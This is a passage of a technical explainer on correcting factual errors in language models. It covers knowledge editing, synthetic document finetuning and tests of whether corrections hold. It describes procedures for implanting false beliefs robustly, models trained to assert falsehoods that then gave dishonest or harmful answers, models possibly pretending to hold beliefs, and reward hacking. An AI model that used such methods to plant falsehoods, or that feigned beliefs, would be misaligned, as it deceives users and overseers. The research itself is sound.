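| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect on the first three models. Gemini adopted nearly every false statement by default but rejected most of them when told to rely on its own knowledge, so its usual behaviour is probably a learned tendency to defer to documents.

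Every statement in this study was false, so the results show how well models reject false statements but not whether they still accept true ones. An instruction to ignore documents would presumably block true corrections too, so telling a model to "use your own knowledge" would work against a user trying to correct a false date in its weights.

Telling a model to follow a document doesn't always work. When the prompt said to use only the document, all five models Jeripity Venkata tested adopted the false statement essentially every time. But *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse on tasks that required following a document when the document contradicted the model's knowledge in an implausible way. Models could also follow a true correction less reliably if it is implausible given their existing knowledge.

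### Whether models show a hypercorrection effect

After people see the right answer, they correct more of their confident errors than their unsure ones. ClashEval found that models adopted a document's answer less often when their own answer was more probable. This seems to be the opposite pattern, but the ClashEval result measures how often models adopted documents, not how often they corrected errors.

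| | Human experiments | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | Wrong | Right and wrong |
| Feedback | True | Mostly false |
| Measure of confidence | Rating | Token probability |
| Outcome | Right answer on a later test | Adoption of the document's answer, right or wrong |

If a model's more probable answers are more often right and most documents are false, the model should reject documents more often when it is confident. This alone could explain ClashEval's downward slope, even if models corrected errors they were confident in as often as errors they were unsure of.

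Jeripity Venkata's study comes closer because it separates right initial answers from wrong ones. When the prompt included a reminder of its earlier answer, Llama 4 adopted the false statement on 83% of the questions it had first answered incorrectly and 57% of those it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant difference. However, the study didn't rank the wrong answers by confidence, and when the first answer was wrong, adopting the false statement only replaced it with another wrong answer.

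There appears to be no published experiment that tests directly for hypercorrection in language models. One could adapt the design that Metcalfe and Eich used with people:

1. Ask a model several thousand open-ended questions and record its answers, their token probabilities and how often it repeats them in fresh samples.
2. In new conversations, show the model its answer. Give true corrections to half of its errors and plausible false ones to the other half, and give false corrections to its right answers.
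3. Ask each question again in different words, either immediately or after a long stretch of unrelated conversation, and add a question that requires reasoning from the answer.
4. For the errors that received true corrections, calculate the gamma correlation between initial confidence and a right answer on the later test.

A positive gamma would show a hypercorrection effect, and a negative one would mean that confident errors are harder to correct. The corrections should come from a user who gives no evidence, because the model might accept nearly all corrections from an authoritative document, leaving too few failures to compare. A long conversation is only a rough substitute for the week's delay in human experiments, because the correction stays in the text the model can read.

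The same experiment could test why any effect occurs. In people, familiarity with the right answer seems to matter more than surprise at being wrong. The researchers could sort the model's errors into recoverable and persistent ones in advance. If the recoverable errors were easier to correct than persistent ones made with equal confidence, prior knowledge would probably be the main reason in models too.

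## Editing single facts in the weights

A developer has to change a model's weights to make a correction last beyond one conversation. Knowledge editing is meant to change the weights so that one chosen fact is corrected and everything else stays the same. It can work for a few isolated facts, but it looks more successful on the usual tests than it is, and most methods damage the model as edits accumulate.

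### How far training has to move a confident error

The obvious way to correct a fact is to train the model on the right answer. Training adjusts the raw scores, or logits, that the model turns into probabilities. Suppose the wrong answer has probability p_w, the right one has p_r, and training can move each logit freely. The standard training loss, −ln p_r, pushes the right answer's logit up in proportion to 1 − p_r and the wrong one's down in proportion to p_w. Then

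push on the gap = 1 − p_r + p_w

gap to close = ln(p_w / p_r)

| | Confident error | Unsure error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Push on the gap | 1.94 | 1.10 |
| Gap to close | 4.55 | 0.41 |

The learning signal from the confident error is about 1.8 times as strong, but the gap between the wrong and right answers is about 11 times as wide. The signal also weakens as the gap closes, so the right answer needs roughly seven times as many small steps to become as likely as the wrong one. As in the surprise account of hypercorrection, the confident error produces a stronger signal, but the extra strength is far too small to make up for the wider gap.

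Training can't change one answer's logit in isolation, because the same weights produce the answers to other questions. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the destructive gradients that make finetuned models forget come mainly from "confident conflicts", where the model is sure of something other than the training text. A developer could reduce forgetting by training less on such examples, but these include the examples that would correct confident errors.

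### A fact as a key and a value

Locate-and-edit methods calculate the new weights directly instead of training the whole model in small steps. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best known of these methods, ROME (rank-one model editing). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a small OpenAI model, stores facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a large effect. Most of this effect came from the layers' feedforward parts, which process each token separately.

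They therefore treat a feedforward weight matrix W as a store of facts. It takes in a key vector k that represents the subject and outputs a value vector v that represents information about the subject, so v = Wk.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, recorded an error that can show the steps. Llama 3 8B said that the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago is Pierrepont Hill, when it is El Cerro del Aripo. ROME would correct this as follows:

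1. Run "Trinidad and Tobago" through the model after each of 50 short random texts, and record the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. The average is the key, k\*.
2. Search for an output v\* that makes the model complete "The highest point of Trinidad and Tobago is" with "El Cerro del Aripo". The search also tries to keep the model's completions of "Trinidad and Tobago is a" as they were. No weights change yet.
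3. Replace W with

   Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

C summarizes the keys of other facts and is estimated from Wikipedia text. The formula makes Ŵk\* equal v\* exactly while changing the other stored facts as little as possible.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with k\* = (1, 1), a current output of (3, 1) and v\* = (−2, 6). The output has to change by (−5, 5). If C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, other subjects' keys are mostly larger in their first number than in their second, so ROME makes most of the change depend on the second number. The output for k\* then changes by the full (−5, 5), while the output for another subject, with key (1, 0), changes by a fifth of that, or (−1, 1). Without C, the other subject's output would change by half of (−5, 5).

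The model's confidence in the error probably matters in step 2. If the model assigns a high probability to Pierrepont Hill, v\* may have to be further from the old output, which would also move the outputs for all overlapping keys further.

High confidence in a belief doesn't seem to prevent an edit. To test editing on difficult cases, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that start with a low probability compared with the truth. After each ROME edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the right answer a higher probability than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary finetuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%.

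These results are good evidence that the edits work on this test, but weaker evidence that the method finds where a fact is stored. Huang and colleagues cite later work by Hase and others, who found that the tracing experiment gives no insight into which layer is best to edit. ROME also stores a fact in only one direction, so the model would need a second edit to answer which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point.

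### Thousands of facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to many facts with a method called MEMIT. It puts the keys of all the new facts in the columns of a matrix K₁, and the changes their values need in a matrix R. The change to a layer's weights is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ plays the same role as C and sets how much weight the old facts get. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal, but ROME requires the layer to store the new fact exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the error. If C₀ equals the C of the two-number example, MEMIT makes 56% of the requested change for Trinidad and Tobago, and the other subject's output moves by 11% of it instead of 20%.

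MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the change needed for El Cerro del Aripo, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest, so each layer contributes about equally. After 10,000 edits with real facts, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of the rephrased ones correctly. When ROME was applied to the same facts one after another, the scores were 21.0% and 19.6%.

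Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect old facts more strictly. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀, find the directions that those keys don't use (the null space), and build a matrix P that keeps only those directions. An edit of the form ΔP then leaves the outputs for the protected keys unchanged:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

If K_p holds the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the edit small, the full update is

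ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

In the two-number example, suppose the second number is zero in every protected key. Without I, AlphaEdit makes the whole change depend on the second number. The key (1, 1) now gives (−2, 6), and the output for (1, 0) doesn't change.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had succeeded on 98.9% of the CounterFact statements, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. However, its guarantee covers only the sampled keys at the edited layers. Real keys rarely leave any direction completely unused, so the method treats the least used directions as unused. The model gave the right answer a higher probability on 89.5% of prompts about similar subjects before the edits, but on only 67.9% afterward.

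### Editing errors that models really make

Many editing benchmarks don't check whether the model was wrong to begin with. On three popular ones, Llama 2 7B already got between 37% and 61% right before any edit. Huang and colleagues therefore built HalluEditBench from each model's own errors. They turned Wikidata facts from nine domains, such as geography, health and business, into questions, dropped those with several right answers, and kept about 2,000 wrong answers from each of three models, more than 6,000 in all. They then scored edits on five measures:

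| Measure | Example question | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Generalization | Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | No |
| Portability | In which mountain range is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | Northern Range |
| Locality | What is the capital of Trinidad and Tobago? | The same as before the edit |
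| Robustness | Your answer is wrong. Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point? | Yes, for up to ten rounds |

The comparison covers seven methods. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt, and GRACE keeps corrections in a separate lookup table. The other five are ROME, MEMIT, two ways of finetuning a single layer (FT-L and FT-M), and LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's own. The table ranks them by efficacy. The locality results are for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

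| Method | Efficacy rank | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1 | Worse than no edit | Below 40% |
| ICE | 2 | Clearly better | About 60% on Llama 3 |
| LoRA | 3 | Worse on some types of question | Below 40% |
| ROME | 4 | Little gain at best | Below 40% |
| MEMIT | 5 | Little gain at best | Below 40% |
| FT-M | 6 | Little gain at best | About 80% on Mistral |
| FT-L | 7 | Worse on some types of question | Below 40% |

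Some methods did much worse than they had on earlier benchmarks. FT-M scored almost 100% on the three older benchmarks but corrected only about 60% of the errors of Llama 2 and Mistral. Most methods also scored lower than the unedited model on portability, which tests facts that follow from the edited one.

The low locality scores make sense for ROME, because its key depends on the subject and not on the question. A question about the capital of Trinidad and Tobago produces much the same key, so it also gets the new output. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of single edits, found few side effects on unrelated questions. A single edit therefore seems to damage mainly other facts about the same subject.

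Weight edits had an advantage when the user pushed back. On Llama 3 and Mistral, the robustness scores of ROME and MEMIT barely changed over ten rounds in which the user said the answer was wrong, while ICE and GRACE did poorly. On Llama 2, every method's score fell sharply. But "Yes" was always the right reply in this test, so a model inclined to agree with any suggestion could also score well.

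HalluEditBench doesn't measure confidence, so its errors include guesses. Some of the errors were also recoverable, because the unedited models answered some of the generalization questions correctly. The results are therefore about factual errors in general, and don't show whether persistent errors are harder to edit than recoverable ones.

### Tests that supply part of the answer

Many editing studies use teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer. To test "El Cerro del Aripo", the program supplies "El Cerro del", regardless of what the model would have written, and checks whether the model predicts "Aripo" next. The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides any errors after that point.

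Yang and colleagues took questions that models had answered incorrectly from three standard question sets, edited in the correct answers, and tested the models as a user would encounter them. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. They then made the usual test more realistic one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The WISE method stores edits in a side memory.

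| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instructions added | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model writes every token itself | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

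The last change lowered the scores of ROME, MEMIT and FT-M the most. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating the name. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, another answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A reader might still accept the repeated name as a correct answer, so part of this drop reflects damage to the model's writing rather than a failure to store the fact.

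GRACE ranked first for efficacy in HalluEditBench but fails completely here, probably because its lookup table responds only to prompts very close to the one used for the edit. HalluEditBench measured efficacy with the original question, whereas adding instructions alone cut GRACE's score by more than half.

### Many edits in a row

A developer who corrects errors as users report them will edit the same model repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, average success fell to about 10%, and models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the questions correctly. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but on Llama 3 it destroyed almost all of the model's performance on unrelated questions. MEMIT, which was designed for batch editing, did better when all 1,000 edits were made at once, but still succeeded on less than 30%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic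 Forgetting* (2024) likewise found that later edits erase earlier ones, although MEMIT forgot just over a third as many edited facts as ROME.

AlphaEdit remains effective through more edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed its main results after 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table shows how often the new answer was more probable than the old one, so 50% is no better than chance.

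| Edits | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.3% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 97.8% |

GPT-J's recovery is odd, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether a fault in the evaluation explains it. The damage to Llama 3's other abilities is clearer. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU exam questions had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on a reading test from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

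The method transferred to Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers have a different structure. Even when the probabilities looked good after 2,000 edits, the edited models often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or a bug in the published code caused this.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, suggest why small edits can do so much harm. A model's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts them by c in a direction where their typical size is s, then

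relative change = |c| / s

A shift of 0.01 is negligible in a direction where the signal is typically about 10, but it is ten times the signal in a direction where 0.001 is typical. Shifts from repeated edits can add up in these weak directions. Larger relative changes were associated with worse performance for ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis to test. They also report consistent trends for facts held with high and low confidence, which suggests that confident errors are not a special case for these methods.

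Editing is also harder in models that reason before answering. Ren and colleagues found that an edited model could predict the right next token and then return to the old fact in its reasoning. *CRANE* (2026), which studied reasoning models that also process images, found that finetuning and LoRA changed the weights enough for the new fact to generalize, but destroyed the models' reasoning format.

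### When to edit, retrieve or retrain

Editing is a reasonable way to correct a few isolated facts in an open model. It is also fast. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J took about nine hours, or roughly three seconds each. The corrected model needs no search system and answers as quickly as before. It may also give the new fact more consistently when challenged than a model that only has it in the prompt.

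Whether the edits are worth making depends on their side effects. Suppose editing corrected 55% of the 60 confident errors in the audit, about what ROME achieved with single edits in the most realistic test. The model would gain 33 right answers, but it would lose 35 if editing also spoiled 5% of its 700 confident right answers. A developer should therefore retest a sample of the right answers after editing, including some about the same subjects as the edits, and let the model write full replies in both tests.

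Retrieval is usually safer when there are many corrections or the facts keep changing. Ren and colleagues compared weight editing with SCR, a system that stores corrections as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. After a series of edits to a reasoning model based on Llama 8B, SCR answered 90% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method. On unrelated questions, SCR scored 15.5%, the same as the unedited model, and AlphaEdit scored 8%. SCR only had to search the corrections, which is much easier than finding the right page on the web. Retrieval also makes each answer slower, and it can't help someone who runs the model without the search system.

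Retraining makes more sense when the developer is already preparing a new version of the model, or when the model uses the false claim to reason about other things. Correcting the model's answer about the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago requires changing only one association. But if a model shared the physics student Dev's misconception about force, it would need new answers to questions about balls, books and carts, and no single key covers all of those questions.

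## Retraining on documents, and testing whether the new belief holds

Synthetic document finetuning, which imitates pretraining, can change beliefs that affect many answers, like Dev's about force. A developer has a language model write thousands of varied documents that all treat one claim as true, then trains the target model on them. The resulting beliefs often hold up well. But most of the evidence comes from experiments on implanting falsehoods, and correcting a falsehood could be easier or harder.

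### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The most thorough study comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, think of ideas for each type, and write the documents.
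3. Have it criticize and revise each document once.
4. Put the same short marker at the start of every document, and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. Train the target model to predict all of this text except the marker.

The marker and the web pages help keep the claim out of unrelated conversations. One model trained on a false story about the drug Relyvrio brought it up when asked how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases. Step 4 made this much rarer without greatly weakening the belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that adding unrelated text reduces a model's bias towards the new topic, but can affect how strongly the model believes the claim.

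Documents to correct the museum's opening date might include a guidebook entry, a biography of the architect and a school worksheet, all consistent with 1878. Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of this variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its ability to use the claim in other contexts. Stating the claim clearly and consistently helped more than making the documents realistic, and attributing it to famous institutions made no difference.

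The documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate. For plausible claims, 10,000 documents were enough to produce high scores on direct questions, and would cost about $20. At that price, documents for all 60 confident errors in the audit would cost about $1,200, not counting training.

### How deep the implanted beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by plausibility, based partly on whether an event fell before or after the model's cutoff, the date its training text ends.

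| Type of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights protections in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

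They compared document training with prompting, using the most effective of 20 prompts written by Claude, and with the weight-editing method AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit handles single associations, so they had to break each story into one-sentence edits. This put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, though adding more edits per sentence brought no consistent improvement.

They set out to measure what they call belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. It has three parts: whether the model uses the claim in other contexts, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny, and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent true statements.

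For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, models in the first part wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about bakery safety rules, and estimated what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the truth. Models given a false claim through documents or a prompt generally used it, though less so in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't use the false claim.

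Some of this apparent reasoning could be recall, because the stories behind the documents included consequences of the claims. One claim was that financial traders are unconsciously drawn to certain mathematical ratios. When asked to estimate tuition income from degrees combining psychology and finance, the document-trained model cited a brain-scan study from the story behind that claim. This shows that the claim can influence a distantly related task, but not that the model worked out the connection itself.

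In the second part, models trained on documents behaved differently from prompted models. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. The prompted model correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, but the document-trained model still said it had passed by 52% to 48%. Most document-trained beliefs also persisted when the model was asked to find the errors in a passage stating the claim, and through four rounds of debate with a model arguing against it.

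More reasoning didn't help much either. In tests of six claims, Qwen3-32B, which reasons before answering, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Beliefs that contradicted basic science remained brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it.

Documents that contradicted a claim had more effect than arguments against it. When a search tool returned the true account, belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. But when the tool returned a false account, the original model's belief in the true one fell about as much, so ordinary knowledge is similarly vulnerable to contradicting documents.

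For the third part, truth probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most blatantly false claims. The probes gave similar results for models that were only prompted with the claims, even though those models often abandoned the claims when challenged. A standard probe is therefore not enough to show that a model deeply believes a claim.

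Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained on 20 false and 20 true claims. They trained this probe on examples of implanted claims and tested it on a claim left out of its training. It still failed to detect the false events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it, but it detected the less plausible claims. It may have detected them partly from the style of the documents, which used words expressing surprise unusually often.

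A document-trained model might only be pretending to hold the new belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this remains possible, and that checking an implanted belief is about as hard as checking any other. Slocum and colleagues tested for pretense by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. That model did well on direct questions but, unlike the document-trained models, did poorly when also told to scrutinize its reasoning.

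### Replacing a falsehood with the truth

All 24 claims were false. Correcting a confident error means replacing a falsehood with the truth, and there are reasons to expect this to be easier than teaching a falsehood. The truth is consistent with most of what the model knows, and a search is more likely to turn up evidence for it. If the error is recoverable, the model already has the right answer in its weights. People correct errors more readily when they half know the right answer, and something similar seems to hold for document training. On most of Slocum and colleagues' measures, the probability a model gave to a false claim before training explained about 60% of the variation between claims.

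However, that measure depends on what is plausible to the model, not on what is true. If a model assigns 95% probability to 1887 and 1% to the correct date, 1878, the correction is implausible to it. And if a model shared Dev's misconception about force, a textbook account of motion could conflict with as many of its beliefs as the inverse cube law does with an ordinary model's. An isolated date is therefore probably easier to correct than to falsify, but a misconception that supports many other beliefs could be as hard to remove as an egregious falsehood is to implant.

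*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* offers some evidence that confidence alone doesn't keep a belief from changing. After document training, the model's ratings of statements related to the implanted claim shifted most when it had initially rated them very likely or very unlikely. But this could be because those ratings had more room to move in the expected direction.

A more direct test would train a falsehood into a model and then train the truth back in. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal* (Le-Cascarino), a small course project, uses this design with 34 eligible questions. Even a large version would leave some doubt, because a recently implanted error may be easier to reverse than one learned in pretraining. The model had learned the truth before the experiment and may still have it stored.

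A correction that only changes what the model says could also do harm. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 events whose real outcomes it had already learned. They made two sets of training examples for each event. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave the model a coherent story in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions and stories from the examples before training.

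All the models trained on the first set asserted the false outcomes, but some still represented the truth more strongly than others. To measure this, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truth probe:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of trained-in statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

A high value means the old belief is still there. Across the events, this value had a correlation of 0.96 with how often the model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or dishonest ones, to unrelated questions. Models trained on the coherent story gave such answers less often for 11 of the 12 events. Surviving belief can't fully explain this difference, because their rate of misaligned answers also rose more slowly as the value increased.

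Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish a true update from a false one when both contradict what it believes. If so, a true correction might only half succeed, leaving the model saying 1878 while still representing 1887 as true. They didn't test true corrections of false beliefs, because their true examples agreed with what the model already believed. Until someone does, it makes sense to explain a correction instead of ordering the model to repeat it.

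A refutation text that repeats a misconception before rejecting it helps human readers, but it could backfire in training. When Slocum and colleagues added a warning to each document that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief, only belief in egregious claims fell. Those documents still asserted the claim after the warning, so an actual refutation might work better. Still, it is safer for most of the documents to state 1878 without mentioning 1887.

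A developer with many corrections might prefer to train only once. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents about thousands of claims, placing the relevant claim before each document in a reserved part of the prompt. They then put new claims there. The share of replies that acted on the claim without citing the prompt was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The model gave up these beliefs more easily under pressure than beliefs from training on a single claim. The method could also deliver true corrections, but anyone able to write in the reserved part of the prompt could use it to implant falsehoods.

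### What else should change

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether changing one fact also changes the facts that depend on it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing the identity of the musician Prince's sibling. The table extends that example to all six categories in RippleEdits. The scores, from *SUIT* (2025), cover 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects.

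| Question after the edit | Right answer | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | The new sibling | 100% | 13% |
| What does Prince's sibling do for a living? | The new sibling's profession | 48% | 26% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The new sibling | 0% | 0% |
| Who is the new sibling's sibling? | Prince | 21% | 19% |
| Who are Prince's other siblings? | The same as before | 100% | 7% |
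| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | 60% | 22% |

To answer the third question, the model has to identify the founder of Paisley Park Records as Prince, then recall Prince's new sibling. Both methods probably fail because their edits respond to Prince's name, which isn't in the question. The perfect score on the first question is less impressive than it looks, because *PropMEND* (2025) warns that models can answer such questions by copying from the edited fact.

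Ordinary finetuning also has trouble with two-step questions. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested 213 questions per model in which the new fact was the first step, as in the question about the sibling's profession. Finetuned models answered only about 30% correctly. The paper attributes this to finetuning storing the new fact as an answer to give, not in a form the next reasoning step can use. Its own method, which aims to fix this, did better than the original models did on the same questions using their own knowledge.

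Another approach is to change the connected facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% higher average score than the best earlier method, with the largest gain on four-step questions. The developer has to know in advance which other facts must change.

Training on documents can spread a change further, but not reliably. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly two Llama 3 models represented a claim and its likely consequences as true. Training on false baking advice raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 0.53 for the claim and 0.27 for its consequences. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.38 for the claim, but the score for the consequences fell by 0.02. The smaller model's scores also changed for unrelated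 statements that should have stayed the same. Slocum and colleagues got better results with a much larger model, though they judged its answers instead of applying probes to the consequences.

Some of the old belief can also remain. *ThinkEval* (2025) asks an edited model a series of single-step questions and counts the edit as incomplete if someone could work out the original fact from the answers. For Harry Potter's school, it built 100 chains of questions leading back to Hogwarts.

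### An acceptance test for corrections

A developer could use the same six tests for any correction, whether it comes from an edit, documents or a later training run. In the examples, the model used to answer 1887 and should now answer 1878.

| Test | Example | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasings | Ask in ten different ways, including in other languages, when the museum first admitted visitors | The model has tied the new date to particular wordings |
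| Implications | Ask whether someone could have visited in 1880 | The model can repeat the new date but doesn't reason from it |
| Use in a task | Have the model plan the museum's 150th anniversary, which falls in 2028 | The model doesn't use the new date unless asked for it |
| True and false arguments | Argue for 1887, then offer true corrections to some of the model's other errors | Accepting 1887 means the correction is weak; rejecting the true corrections means the model is stubborn |
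| Unrelated facts | Ask for other museums' dates and repeat the 700 confident right answers from the audit | The training has damaged other knowledge |
| Later training | Repeat all the other tests after the model's next round of training | The correction doesn't last, so the developer must apply it again |

Testers should ask the model each question in several fresh conversations, both before and after the correction. They should set the pass mark by running the same test on similar facts that the model has always known. If the model abandons those facts in 20% of debates and the corrected date in 22%, the correction is about as robust as ordinary knowledge. If it abandons the corrected date in 60%, the correction is shallow.

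The developer should also keep the test questions out of the training documents and avoid training the model to pass the test. Sutradhar and Roger tried rewarding their model when it acted on a claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. The model's scores on several belief tests rose, but they acknowledge that training on one of their own measures made the results harder to trust.

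Unrelated facts need checking because retraining can damage a model's knowledge of them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that training a model on facts it didn't know made it forget facts it already knew. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the gap between the 8-billion-parameter model's average scores for true and false statements was 0.88 before training. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false claims, but hardly changed after training on ordinary conversations. Training on true corrections might not have this effect, but training on mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so falsehood isn't the only possible cause.

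Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, though their scores on standard ability tests held up. The unrelated questions should therefore include some about invented people and places.

Later training can undo a correction that passed every other test. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive further fine-tuning less well than facts from pretraining. It suggests that edits are fragile because they change only a few layers or rely on a single phrasing. Training on varied documents avoids reliance on a single phrasing and may change more layers, so corrections made this way could last longer.

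Beliefs instilled by retraining on documents won't always last, or have the effect the developer intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to stop later reward hacking from making the model misaligned more generally, but they didn't. That belief was about how to interpret behaviour, so the result may be weak evidence about whether a corrected belief about a date would last.

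The retest should check that the model gives the right answer, not just that it has stopped giving the old one. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes an edit that changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". After further finetuning, the model answered "London".
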